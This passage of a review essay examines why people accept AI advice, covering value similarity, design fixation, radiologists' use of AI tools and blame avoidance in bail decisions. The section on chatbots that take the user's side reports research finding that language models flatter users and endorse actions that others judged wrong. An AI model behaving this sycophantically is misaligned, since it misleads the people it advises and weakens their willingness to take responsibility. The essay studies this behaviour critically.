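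### What people do with the advice

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, measured decisions rather than trust. Participants chose which patient should receive a kidney, either without AI or with recommendations from an AI whose ethical priorities were similar to or different from their own. The dissimilar AI affected decisions more overall, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their minds if its priorities were similar to theirs.

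These two results are compatible, because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often and so has more chances to change someone's mind. Narayanan and colleagues report that the higher rate of switching towards the similar AI came from the recommendations themselves, not from participants perceiving the AI as similar, so it may not show that people defer to shared values.

This could happen if people disagree with a similar AI mainly about close calls. Suppose a person rates how much more deserving one patient is than the other on a scale from −10 to 10, and all ratings are equally likely. A similar AI's rating differs from hers by up to 2 points in either direction and a dissimilar AI's by up to 8, with all differences within each range equally likely. She ignores where the advice comes from and defers to it only when her own rating is within 1 point of zero.

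| Invented example, 1,000 dilemmas | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI disagrees with her | 50 | 200 |
| She changes her decision | 38 | 47 |
| Share of disagreements in which she gives way | 75% | 23% |

The example reproduces both results, even though the woman in it pays no attention to the AI's values. She defers when she doesn't much mind who gets the kidney, and Simon thought people would accept authority most readily in such cases. To test whether similarity has its own effect, researchers would need to compare disagreements over equally close dilemmas.

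In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people an AI's supposed values changes how much they rely on it when writing. The 149 participants, in India and the United States, each wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some first saw bar charts of these values, based on the AI's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI.

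| Condition | Participants | Share of text from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No values shown | 40 | 36% |
| AI's values shown before writing | 39 | 24% |

Two other groups answered the same survey questions before they saw the AI's values, and one of these groups saw their answers side by side with the AI's. Neither relied on the AI significantly less than the group that saw no values. Across all three groups that saw the AI's values, reliance was about 20 per cent lower in relative terms than in the group that saw none.

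The fall from 36 to 24 per cent is less certain than the published test makes it appear. Gao and colleagues counted each person's two texts as separate observations, although someone who relies on the AI for one text will probably do so for the other. If the correlation between the two texts is above roughly 0.4, the difference no longer passes the strict threshold they set.

Seeing any list of values might remind people that the AI's suggestions have a slant and encourage them to write in their own words, so even a real fall in the use of suggestions wouldn't show that people reject an AI with different values. If a mismatch were the cause, people who saw their own values beside the AI's should have cut back most, and they didn't.

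Gao and colleagues found that people whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences in social values. This result was exploratory, and the analysis controlled for people's knowledge of AI but not for their country. Indian participants took 44 per cent of their text from the AI, compared with 18 per cent for Americans. If the two groups also differed in how close their values were to the AI's, some other difference between them, such as how they usually write in English, could explain the link. The high Indian figure also fits poorly with the idea that shared values increase reliance, because language models tend to express Western values.

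People can also pick up a model's opinions without being told it has any. Gao and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and others in which writing suggestions from an opinionated model shifted users' social attitudes. Shared values can't explain a model's influence on people who disagree with it.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

In most of these experiments, advisers whose values were similar to the participant's also gave advice closer to what the participant already thought. A person may follow such advice because she already agrees with it, even if she has no idea what the adviser values.

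Two experiments on public-sector decisions compared how people respond to advice from algorithms and from human experts. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They showed no greater tendency to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and expert advice.

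This pattern, called selective adherence, doesn't require participants to think that the algorithm shares their values, since they learned nothing about its values. Satisficing could explain it just as well, because people are less likely to consider how a prediction could be wrong when it fits a stereotype.

Agreement can also make an adviser seem more competent. Suppose a user is right on 80 per cent of yes/no questions and thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a good one, right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a good adviser will agree with her on 74 per cent of questions and a poor one on 56 per cent. After five agreements in a row, she should put the chance that the adviser is good at about 80 per cent, even if nobody has told her any of the right answers. She would then defer more because she thinks the adviser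 is more expert, and an experimenter who had used agreement to create "similarity" could easily attribute the extra deference to shared values.

Agreement with the user is a poor guide to an adviser's quality if both make the same mistakes. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi point out in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* that algorithms might improve decisions more if their knowledge complemented people's own. A complementary algorithm disagrees with its users more often, so users who judge advisers by agreement may ignore the one that could help them most.

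Researchers could test for the effect of shared values by having an AI give advice on unrelated topics. If a user follows the AI only because she likes its conclusion about immigration, it should not influence her on other topics. If she has decided that it is on her side, she should also follow it more on a question where she has no opinion, such as which savings account to open. She might also do so because she thinks it is clever, so the researchers would have to ask her whether she thinks it is clever as well as whether she thinks it is on her side.

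### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots often agree with their users far more than another person would, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where members vote on who was in the wrong in a dispute. In 51 per cent of the cases where members had blamed the person asking, the models said that person wasn't at fault.

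Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and a chatbot's reply that either took the user's side or didn't, and answered questions as if they were the user. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic chatbot group's ratings differed from the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

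| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People in both experiments also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. In the version published under the same title in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility.

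The trust ratings are a better test of the value account than the ratings of who was right. They suggest that people like an adviser that sides with them and want to use it again, though Cheng and colleagues measured only the intention to return.

Both groups heard from a chatbot, so their ratings of who was right don't show that people deferred more to the sycophantic one. Suppose everyone would have rated themselves 4.5 out of 7 without a chatbot. If the sycophantic chatbot raised ratings by half a point and the critical one lowered them by half a point, the groups would differ by a full point even though the chatbots were equally influential. To compare the chatbots' influence, researchers would need to record people's views of the conflict before the conversation, as in a judge-adviser experiment, or add a group with no chatbot.

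It is also unclear what the flattery made people believe about the chatbot. A user may conclude that it shares her idea of loyalty, that it is kind, or that it has understood the situation unusually well. The higher quality ratings suggest that it seemed more competent, so shared values alone can't explain its appeal. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. A user who reads only her own side has less reason to doubt it, whatever she thinks of the chatbot.

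### Moral advice from advisers people distrust

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) found that people followed moral advice even from advisers described to them as untrustworthy. If people defer because an adviser shares their values, we would expect them to be particularly wary of such advice.

In other studies of moral advice, the results depend on whether researchers ask people what they prefer or observe what they do. A University of Kent study found that people consistently preferred human advisers to AI ones for ethical dilemmas, even when both gave identical advice, according to Medical Economics' *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision making, study finds*. In another experiment on ethical decisions, participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy than AI but less capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations more often. Those participants seem to have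 cared more about an adviser's competence than its moral trustworthiness.

Defenders of the value account have several replies. A warning that an adviser is untrustworthy may make people think it is unreliable without suggesting that its goals differ from theirs. Some people will have already agreed with the advice, and others may have been so torn that any suggestion would have swayed them, as in the kidney example. People may also follow an adviser they don't admire because doing so lets them share the blame for a painful choice.

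These replies make the findings less damaging, but they involve a large concession, because shared values can't be necessary for deference if people follow moral advice without them. Shared values could still make deference more common, but an experiment can show this only if advisers with different values give the same moral advice.

### Varying values and competence separately

An experiment could separate the effects of competence and shared values by using four advisers, one for each combination of high or low competence and similar or dissimilar values. Twyman and colleagues came close to this design in their study of risk estimates, but their advisers were human organisations with nothing to gain by misleading the student participants.

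Researchers could show participants a record of an AI adviser's past answers to establish its competence, and a chart like Li and Xu's to establish its values, so that participants didn't have to infer either from the advice. A chatbot with a visible political leaning would also work, provided it gave everyone the same advice on the test questions. The experiment would follow the judge-adviser sequence and include some wrong advice. Participants would also rate the adviser's knowledge and aims.

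The questions should include some on which the adviser's aims could distort its advice. On those, values and competence ought to interact. Suppose the participant's error variance is 4, a competent adviser's is 1 and a less competent adviser's is 4, and that an adviser with conflicting aims secretly adds 2 units to every estimate. The formula from the paint example gives these best weights on the advice:

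| | Shared aims | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|
| Competent adviser | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Less competent adviser | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Competence adds 0.30 to the best weight when aims are shared and only 0.11 when they conflict. People who treat shared values as a reason to listen to expertise should likewise respond more to competence when the adviser shares their values. If they simply like advisers who resemble them, similarity should add about the same amount of weight at both levels of competence, even on questions where the adviser's aims can't matter.

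Such an experiment would need about 480 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this interaction, if each participant saw one adviser and people's weights varied as much as they did when Logg and colleagues asked about the man in the photograph (a standard deviation of 0.37).

Some results hint that people's reliance on an AI depends more on how capable they think it is than on whether they think it shares their values. When 397 people designed ideal partners for two collaborative tasks with an AI's help, those who thought the AI had greater intellectual abilities relied on it more. Their view of its social abilities didn't predict reliance, even though one task was about finding a trustworthy partner, where those abilities might have seemed particularly relevant. Social ability isn't the same as shared values, however, since a charming adviser can have different goals from the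 person it advises.

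## Think-aloud and interview studies of designers

Designers usually have no single best answer to find, unlike people who estimate a weight or diagnose a disease. Someone designing a bus shelter can always draw another one, and may need days of work to learn whether it is better than the last, so they have to decide when a shelter is good enough. For this reason, design researchers took up Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing long before designers could ask a chatbot for ideas. Their studies show how readily designers settle on an early idea of their own, which gives a baseline for judging how readily they accept one from an AI.

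A designer's standard can also change during the work. Ball and Christensen's (2019) review of the field, *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, found good evidence that designers develop their view of the problem and their solution together. For example, someone who sketches a glass roof for the shelter may only then realise that people will wait there in summer, and add shade to the requirements.

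### Engineers who kept their early ideas

Ball, Maskill and Ormerod (1998), in *Satisficing in engineering design*, examined whether professional designers produce and compare several solutions, as theories of good practice recommend. Six electronic engineers thought aloud while working on an unfamiliar integrated-circuit problem. They did not search for alternatives, and tended to keep early, good-enough ideas even when these showed faults. When they did consider a competing idea, they assessed it only superficially.

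Simon's model doesn't fully explain this. A satisficer who finds that an option falls short should resume searching or lower the standard, and these engineers may have done neither. Ball and colleagues accept that low motivation and limited working memory sometimes play a part, but they think the main cause is that recognising something familiar in a problem brings a known solution to mind, which then makes other solutions harder to recall. If so, reminding engineers of other designs would help more than giving them extra time or pay, and Ball and colleagues were developing a computer system to do this.

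The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. Thinking aloud reveals only what people are considering, so it can't show what they have failed to remember. An engineer who never mentions an alternative may not have recalled one, may have dismissed one quickly, or may have thought looking for one wasn't worth the effort.

A doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Processes in Engineering Design* (1990), also reports that designers commonly concentrated on their initial concepts instead of comparing alternatives. A paper with the same main title models electronic engineers as working "depth-first", taking one idea down to its details before considering another. This habit could make early ideas hard to abandon, because engineers find faults in the details only after doing most of the work. In an experiment on software architecture with 32 students and 40 professionals, most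 participants needed only a few reasons to make a decision, although they could have found more.

Designers seem to be better at avoiding early commitment in teams than alone. Ball and Ormerod (2000), in *Applying ethnography in the analysis and support of expertise in engineering design*, describe a researcher who spent two weeks at a desk in an aerospace company's design office. Their earlier studies had found that even highly skilled designers satisfice when they work alone. In this office, some people, such as the project manager, deliberately kept the team from committing too soon to one solution. Ball and Ormerod had been planning a design-support program that would store old designs and retrieve them on request. Because of what the researcher saw, they decided instead that it should act as a substitute manager and prompt people working alone to look at earlier designs. The finding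 is only suggestive, since it comes from one observer's field notes. But if it is right, studies of people working alone with an AI may overstate how often its first suggestion would survive in a team.

Proposing a rough solution early can help a designer discover what the problem is. Nigel Cross reviewed think-aloud and other studies in *Design Cognition* (2001) and found that designers in different professions work in similar ways. In *Expertise in design* (2004), he suggested that expert designers look like "ill-behaved" problem solvers because they concentrate more on generating solutions than on analysing the problem. Researchers trace this observation to Bryan Lawson's experiments in the 1970s, which compared science students with architecture students. In later think-aloud research, however, designers who let the problem guide their work tended to achieve the best balance of quality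 and creativity.

### Fixation on examples

Designers can also become stuck on someone else's idea. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith called this "design fixation", which they described as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". In four experiments, they gave participants the same design problem but showed only some of them an example solution. Those who saw the example produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs were more like the example. People in such experiments sometimes copy features that don't suit the task.

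Fixation can look like deference, but the causes differ. Someone who copies an example without noticing hasn't judged it good enough and may not consider its author an expert. If a designer's final drawing resembles an AI's suggestion, a researcher can't tell from the drawing alone whether the designer trusted the AI, settled for its idea or fixated on it.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI image generator makes fixation worse. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. A third could then use the image generator Midjourney, a third could use Google's image search, and a third had neither. Two raters who didn't know the aims of the experiment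 counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

The published estimates imply that a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of 14 features with the example when people had no help, 4.6 when they had image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. (These counts are converted from the model's scores on a bell curve, which were −0.71, −0.44 and −0.39.) The evidence that each tool increased fixation is strong. The gap between the two tools is much smaller than its margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that AI images cause more fixation than ordinary ones.

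Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that some of the fixation began with the prompts. A participant who describes the example avatar to Midjourney, for instance, gets four more pictures like it. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketch-based image generator, reviews this experiment and a similar one, and attributes the narrow range of ideas to people's limited skill at describing images in words. That explanation does not involve trust in the AI. The same review describes DesignAID, an AI system built to present diverse ideas, which inspired people more than search tools did. Fixation may therefore depend on how a tool is built and used.

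The feature count measures only copying from the researchers' example, so someone who copied a Midjourney picture that looked nothing like the example would score zero. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues noticed what they call "fixation displacement", in which some participants shifted their attention from the example to the AI's images, but the score doesn't measure how often this happened. The three groups reported similar workloads, so there is no sign that the tools increased fixation by tiring people.

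### Advertisements made with an AI

In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024) asked 36 designers to make social media advertisements for a research group in two 25-minute sessions, one with ChatGPT's image generator and one without AI. Five members of the research group then rated the 105 eligible advertisements without knowing which had involved AI. They rated those made with AI as 13 per cent more creative and 23 per cent weirder, but no more useful or attractive.

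These ratings are compatible with the finding on fixation because the raters judged how creative each advertisement looked, whereas fixation researchers compare a design with an example or with other people's designs. Ten designers could submit similar advertisements that each look original when seen alone.

The study gives only indirect evidence about early acceptance, because Fu and colleagues don't report how many images designers rejected before they chose one. Designers submitted about 1.5 advertisements per session with or without the AI, so they didn't use it to finish more of them. Some of the AI-supported advertisements had obvious flaws, including illegible text and a stray mark on the picture. The designers could use other tools to correct the text, and the makers of the best three designs earned an extra $40.

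These flaws are hard to attribute to deference, because a designer who trusts an AI's taste can still see that a word is illegible. The designers may have decided that the advertisement was good enough, run out of time, or failed to get a better image from the generator. Researchers could distinguish these reasons experimentally by recording every image and asking designers, before they submit, to mark anything they would fix with another hour.

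### Designers who used AI to design AI

Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, looked more directly at why designers accept an AI's ideas. They studied 18 designers with 2 to 24 years of professional experience, all of whom had already used generative AI in design. Each designer worked alone on a video call and imagined an AI product, three years in the future, that would help designers in their work. They built the product around one value, chosen from a list of ten that included efficiency, privacy and trust. They had 20 minutes to sketch an idea using AI tools they knew, while thinking aloud. The researchers then interviewed them for 45 minutes about the product, their use of AI and their work in general.

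Most of the designers chose efficiency as their value. They tended to get suggestions that seemed to fit, and started sketching with little difficulty. Designers who chose values such as creativity or sustainability had to rephrase their requests more often and rejected more of the AI's output.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues report that 13 of the 18 designers accepted the AI's ideas too early. They attribute this to "technical authority", which they think arises when a suggestion uses convincing technical language and seems to fit the designer's stated value. One designer said that ChatGPT had proposed machine learning for the product in terms the designer recognised and could connect to the chosen value. The designer accepted the proposal and realised only later that one AI had been defining what another AI could be. The researchers call this "extended satisficing". They contrast it with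 ordinary satisficing, which is usually explained by limited time, mental load or scarce resources, and write that acceptance "did not stem from time pressure".

The designers' accounts describe more than one kind of acceptance. The designer who accepted the machine-learning proposal had exchanged several messages with the AI and thought its ideas were solid and related to the chosen value, so this designer did assess the content, if only weakly. Another designer asked the AI what problems designers face and didn't question the answer or know where it came from, even though they had three years' experience of the job. This is closer to deference in the strict sense. The count of 13 doesn't separate people who judged a suggestion too generously from people who didn't judge it at all.

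The researchers also give no rule for distinguishing accepting an idea too early from making a reasonable choice. Their count comes from notes they took while the designers thought aloud. The example codebook they published for the interviews has categories for value tensions and the designer's sense of control, but none for technical authority or early acceptance. Even if every judgement was correct, 13 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 88 per cent.

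The study also had no group that worked without AI, and engineers commit to early ideas even without an adviser. If 13 of 18 designers would have settled just as quickly on an idea of their own, the AI changed the source of the idea but not how soon they stopped looking. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues note that many of the efficiency sketches had similar features, such as automated workflows and lists of prioritised tasks, and suggest that the AI shaped the sketches more than the designers realised. But designers who care about efficiency might well draw such features without AI.

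### Whether time pressure played a part

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave every designer 20 minutes, so their study can't show what the designers would have done with more time. Giving some of them two hours could have tested this. The researchers acknowledge that the short session left designers fewer chances to reconsider their values as the idea developed.

In the study with the AI product, 20 minutes may have been too little time to develop and compare three ideas. Designers also had to write prompts, read the replies and talk throughout, and two of them described the effort of putting their values into words for the AI as "cognitively taxing". The limit wasn't unusually tight, though. In a trial with 11 other designers, 15 minutes had been enough to produce an idea and a rough sketch, so the researchers allowed five more. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues chose 20 minutes for the avatar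 task because it is the median in earlier fixation experiments.

The designers' pace seems at first to count against the researchers' claim. They report that people who moved quickly from a value to a concept were more likely to accept the AI's authority, while those who slowed down noticed more gaps and risks. Yet designers chose their own pace, so this pattern doesn't establish that haste caused acceptance either. People who accept a suggestion early will finish early, whatever their reason for accepting it. The choice of value could also affect both pace and acceptance, as in this invented example:

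| Invented example | Worked fast | Worked slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chose efficiency | 8 designers, 90% accept early | 2 designers, 90% accept early |
| Chose another value | 2 designers, 50% accept early | 6 designers, 50% accept early |
| All designers | 10 designers, 82% accept early | 8 designers, 60% accept early |

These rates produce 13 early acceptances among 18 designers, as in the study. Pace has no effect in the example, but fast workers seem much more likely to accept early because designers who chose efficiency both worked faster and found more of the AI's ideas acceptable.

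Pausing is just as hard to interpret because, like the cognitive forcing functions in earlier experiments, it could help both someone who was saving effort and someone who trusted the AI's expertise. A product design manager with 20 years' experience, who specialised in AI, described taking the first coherent answer, then deliberately questioning it and finding problems. This account suggests that expertise won't always stop people from accepting an answer early, though Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues expect novices to find it harder to notice that they are doing this and stop.

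Much of the evidence about motives comes from what designers said in interviews afterwards. A designer who realizes during an interview that they overlooked other ideas may be more comfortable saying "the AI sounded authoritative" than "I wanted to finish". The interviews also asked people to reflect on their use of AI, which could have made the AI's influence seem more important than time pressure. Comments that designers made as they accepted the AI's suggestions would be better evidence, but even those might not reveal a cause the designers hadn't noticed.

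People may satisfice even without time pressure, because searching takes effort. The designers received a $35 gift card for taking part, and nobody was going to build the product, so a quick, plausible idea may have been enough. To test the effect of time, researchers would need to assign the time limits at random. If 72 per cent of designers accept an idea early with a short limit and 52 per cent do with a generous one, an experiment would need about 180 designers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

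### Technical language and a fitting value

The suggestions that used technical language also seemed to fit the designers' values, so the study can't show which of these mattered or whether both were needed. An experiment could separate them by using four versions of an AI suggestion for a designer who has chosen to prioritize privacy. The AI would propose either a product that protects privacy or one that saves time, described in either technical or plain language. If technical language works as a sign of expertise, it should increase acceptance of both products. If it works mainly by making a fitting idea seem feasible, it should increase acceptance of the privacy product much more. The technical and plain descriptions would have to contain the same information, because a technical description may also give the designer more to judge.

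The designers told the AI what they cared about, so a suggestion could fit their stated values by meeting the brief, without the AI sharing those values. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues judged this fit only from their own reading and the designers' comments, and didn't ask whether the designers thought the AI shared their aims.

The study's main contribution is describing how these cues can combine in a designer's work. Sixteen of the 18 designers had trouble turning their value into anything concrete. One wanted a product that would increase users' creativity, but didn't know what that meant for the interface. In Simon's terms, such a designer has a standard but can't yet tell what would meet it. An AI that answers with a list of specific features provides both a meaning for "creativity" and an option that satisfies it. Technical wording then makes the option seem feasible. The same designer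 later said it was hard to tell their own values apart from ChatGPT's.

The designers found it easier to recognise a bad suggestion than to describe a good one. One felt that the AI's features for giving users control created only "the appearance of choice", but couldn't explain exactly why. Several others rejected ideas that seemed wrong or potentially harmful before they could name a better one. This fits Simon's stricter definition, under which people accept an option only if they can't think of an unsatisfactory outcome. To test whether designers accept ideas early because the AI has helped to set their standard, researchers could ask half of them to write down what the product must do and must never do before they open the AI. If the explanation is right, these designers should reject more suggestions that break their own rules than the others do, even with the same 20 minutes and technical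 language.

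## Evidence from workplaces, courts and everyday chatbot use

Participants in the experiments risked little more than a small bonus by following bad advice, whereas a doctor or judge who follows it may harm someone and have to answer for the decision. Field studies show how such professionals treat advice when the consequences are real, but researchers usually can't control the advice, vary one cause at a time or find out which answers were right.

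### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, based on 33 interviews and observations of more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each used an AI tool: one to find lung cancer on CT scans, one to find breast cancer on mammograms, and one to judge the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. All three tools had good published results, but none explained its answers. The radiologists formed their own opinion before they opened the AI's result, as in a judge-adviser experiment.

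In each department, the AI's output differed from the radiologists' judgment more often than it matched. Only the lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses as a result.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under 3 minutes each on average | 7 or 8 bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Doubt before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
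| Images for checking it | CT slices, viewable from several angles and at different contrasts | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area again and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their minds |

Wolczynski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that advice can take so much effort to process that professionals stop using it. The breast specialists fit that description, and one said of the AI's results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." At three minutes each, 100 patients take five hours, and spending one more minute on each AI result would add an hour and 40 minutes.

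Time pressure therefore seems to have made these radiologists ignore advice, whereas it made people in the alien-medicine experiment follow more of it. This could be because the radiologists had already reached an answer before they saw the advice, and keeping it was quickest.

Workload can't be the whole explanation, because the lung specialists were also under pressure to work fast and still spent extra time on the AI's results. They thought the tool detected nodules that they might miss. One said that he knew his limitations and that the tool was worth the extra time. He examined its advice because he believed in its ability. He and his colleagues relied on the tool without deferring to it, and overruled it when they found only normal tissue.

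The bone specialists could only look again at an X-ray they had already judged, which rarely told them anything new. The tool also gave ages in years and months, such as 11 years and 8 months, while they worked in whole years. In published tests it had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bones were normal in over 95 per cent of cases, but at this hospital it roughly matched the specialists' age estimates in only about a third. Both figures can be right, because two different ages can fall within the normal range. Many of the disagreements may not have affected the child's treatment, in which case ignoring them did little harm.

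Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether professionals examine an AI's results: whether doing so reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other material they can compare the results with. The study covered only three departments, which differed in all these ways at once, so it can't show how much each one matters. Researchers could learn more by comparing the same radiologist on busy and quiet days, if the patients on those days were similar.

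The study also can't show whether ignoring the AI was a mistake, because the radiologists rarely learned what later happened to their patients. In one case, a breast specialist had recalled a patient because of an area the AI hadn't marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the area harmless, consistent with the AI's result, but there was no long-term follow-up to confirm it.

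These were highly trained specialists at a well-funded hospital, and less experienced doctors may behave differently. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and others in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The study also found that novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* also describes both disregard of AI and over-reliance on it as problems in radiology, but it proposes a way to divide the work and reports no new data.

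### Alert fatigue

Hospital software can also interrupt doctors with recommendations they didn't ask for, such as prescription warnings. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to these warnings when there are too many. Wolczynski and colleagues, citing a 2017 study by Ancker and others, report that clinicians accept substantially fewer recommendations when they receive large numbers of them and each takes thought to assess.

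This result could arise because assessing warnings wears doctors out, or because doctors learn that most warnings don't matter. If a doctor gets 60 warnings a day and needs 30 seconds to assess each one, she spends half an hour on them. That is one minute per useful warning if 30 of them matter, but ten minutes if only three do, and she might then reasonably decide to spend the time with patients. In the online experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-rated experts accepted less advice as the session went on even though all of it was good, which favours fatigue as the explanation. Hospital warnings vary in quality, so learning may matter more there. Researchers could separate the two by comparing doctors who receive different numbers of warnings but the same proportion of useful ones.

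A wish to save effort could cause both automation bias and alert fatigue. A doctor saves work by accepting a suggested diagnosis or by dismissing a warning about a prescription she has already written. A study that counts only how often doctors follow advice would record these as opposite tendencies.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

People may also follow a recommendation that they have had time to examine and believe is wrong, because if they ignore it and things go badly, others will ask why. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation gives people information but also sets a default, with a penalty for departing from it.

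One of their examples is a judge who must decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. If released, the defendant may cause trouble by failing to appear or committing a new offence. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance of trouble after considering everything, including the recommendation. Suppose that jailing someone who would have caused no trouble does 1 unit of harm, and that releasing someone who does cause trouble does 3. Release then does 3p units of harm on average and jail does 1 − p, so she should release the defendant if p is 1/4 or less.

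Now suppose that an algorithm has recommended jail, and that the judge would suffer an extra personal cost of 6 units if she released the defendant and trouble followed. Release now costs her 9p on average, while jail still costs 1 − p, so she releases the defendant only if p is 1/10 or less. In general, the highest risk she will accept after a recommendation to jail is

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

where c₁ is the harm from jailing someone needlessly, c₂ is the harm from releasing someone who causes trouble, and Δ is the extra cost of having gone against the recommendation.

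A judge who puts the risk at 15 per cent would release the defendant if she faced no blame, but if she could be blamed, she follows the algorithm's recommendation and jails him. She isn't in a hurry, and she doesn't think the algorithm is more accurate than she is, since her estimate already takes its advice into account. Like the nurse in the theory section who gives a dose she believes is wrong, she has judged the case for herself, so she isn't deferring in the strict sense.

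McLaughlin and Spiess also show how blame can keep a judge from using what they know. In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see a different piece of evidence, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Trouble follows if the two values add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail whenever its own value is above 0.5, and the judge knows this rule. With the costs used above, the results for 1,000 defendants are as follows.

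| Per 1,000 defendants (rounded) | No recommendation | Recommendation, no blame | Recommendation and blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge follows a recommendation to jail | – | 88% | 95% |
| Jailed needlessly | 281 | 141 | 172 |
| Released and caused trouble | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Total harm | 375 | 188 | 199 |

In this example, fear of being blamed for departing from the recommendation prevents about 7 cases of trouble but sends about 31 additional harmless people to jail. The recommendation still does much more good than harm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove, however, that in some settings this fear makes giving any recommendation worse than giving none.

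Some researchers propose that an algorithm should less often give the recommendation that people are afraid to overrule, and should sometimes give none when its prediction is uncertain. In their model, withholding a recommendation helps partly because the judge then has no default to depart from.

### How to recognise blame avoidance

Institutions rarely punish caution as severely as risk. A doctor may annoy an insurer by ordering an unnecessary test, but may face a malpractice suit after skipping a recommended test and missing a disease. A manager who turns down a good applicant never has to explain that person's performance. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect people to be punished more for taking a risk when advised to be cautious than for being cautious when advised to take a risk.

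If so, people who want to avoid blame should follow cautious recommendations more readily than bold ones. There's no particular reason to expect that difference from haste or a general belief in the machine's expertise. The investment experts described earlier did accept an AI's advice against investing more readily than its advice to invest. But they treated the two kinds of advice alike when it came from people, which fear of blame doesn't easily explain.

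The breast specialists only partly fit the model. As it predicts, one said she couldn't cancel a biopsy of a worrying area just because the AI had classified it as normal. But she and her colleagues routinely dismissed areas the AI had marked as suspicious, even though the model implies that they should fear overruling it in this way most. Perhaps the tool marked so many harmless areas that dismissing its marks had become normal practice, and a doctor who does what her colleagues do has less to fear. Lebovitz and colleagues also suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overruled an AI might lead them to examine its results more closely. But such a rule could instead make people defer to the AI more if they expected even a good explanation to count against them.

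Fear of blame encourages people to follow a tool only if doing so protects them. Using ChatGPT did not protect the Butler Snow lawyers, and their firm had warned them about its risks, so fear of blame should have made them look up the citations.

People might treat a recommendation as a default even when nobody is watching. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the finding that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If a judge compares her results with what following the recommendation would have produced, she will feel especially bad when she overrides it and does worse. Researchers could distinguish private regret from fear of blame by telling some decision-makers that nobody who reviews the case will see the recommendation. This should lead decision-makers who fear blame to depart from the recommendation more often, without changing the behaviour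 of those who fear regret.

### Judges and risk scores

The model has no data of its own, but a study of real bail decisions fits part of it. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, the 2023 study by Albright isolated the effect of recommendations on judges and found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. This is consistent with the idea that a recommendation can change how much risk a judge will accept, as well as her estimate of it.

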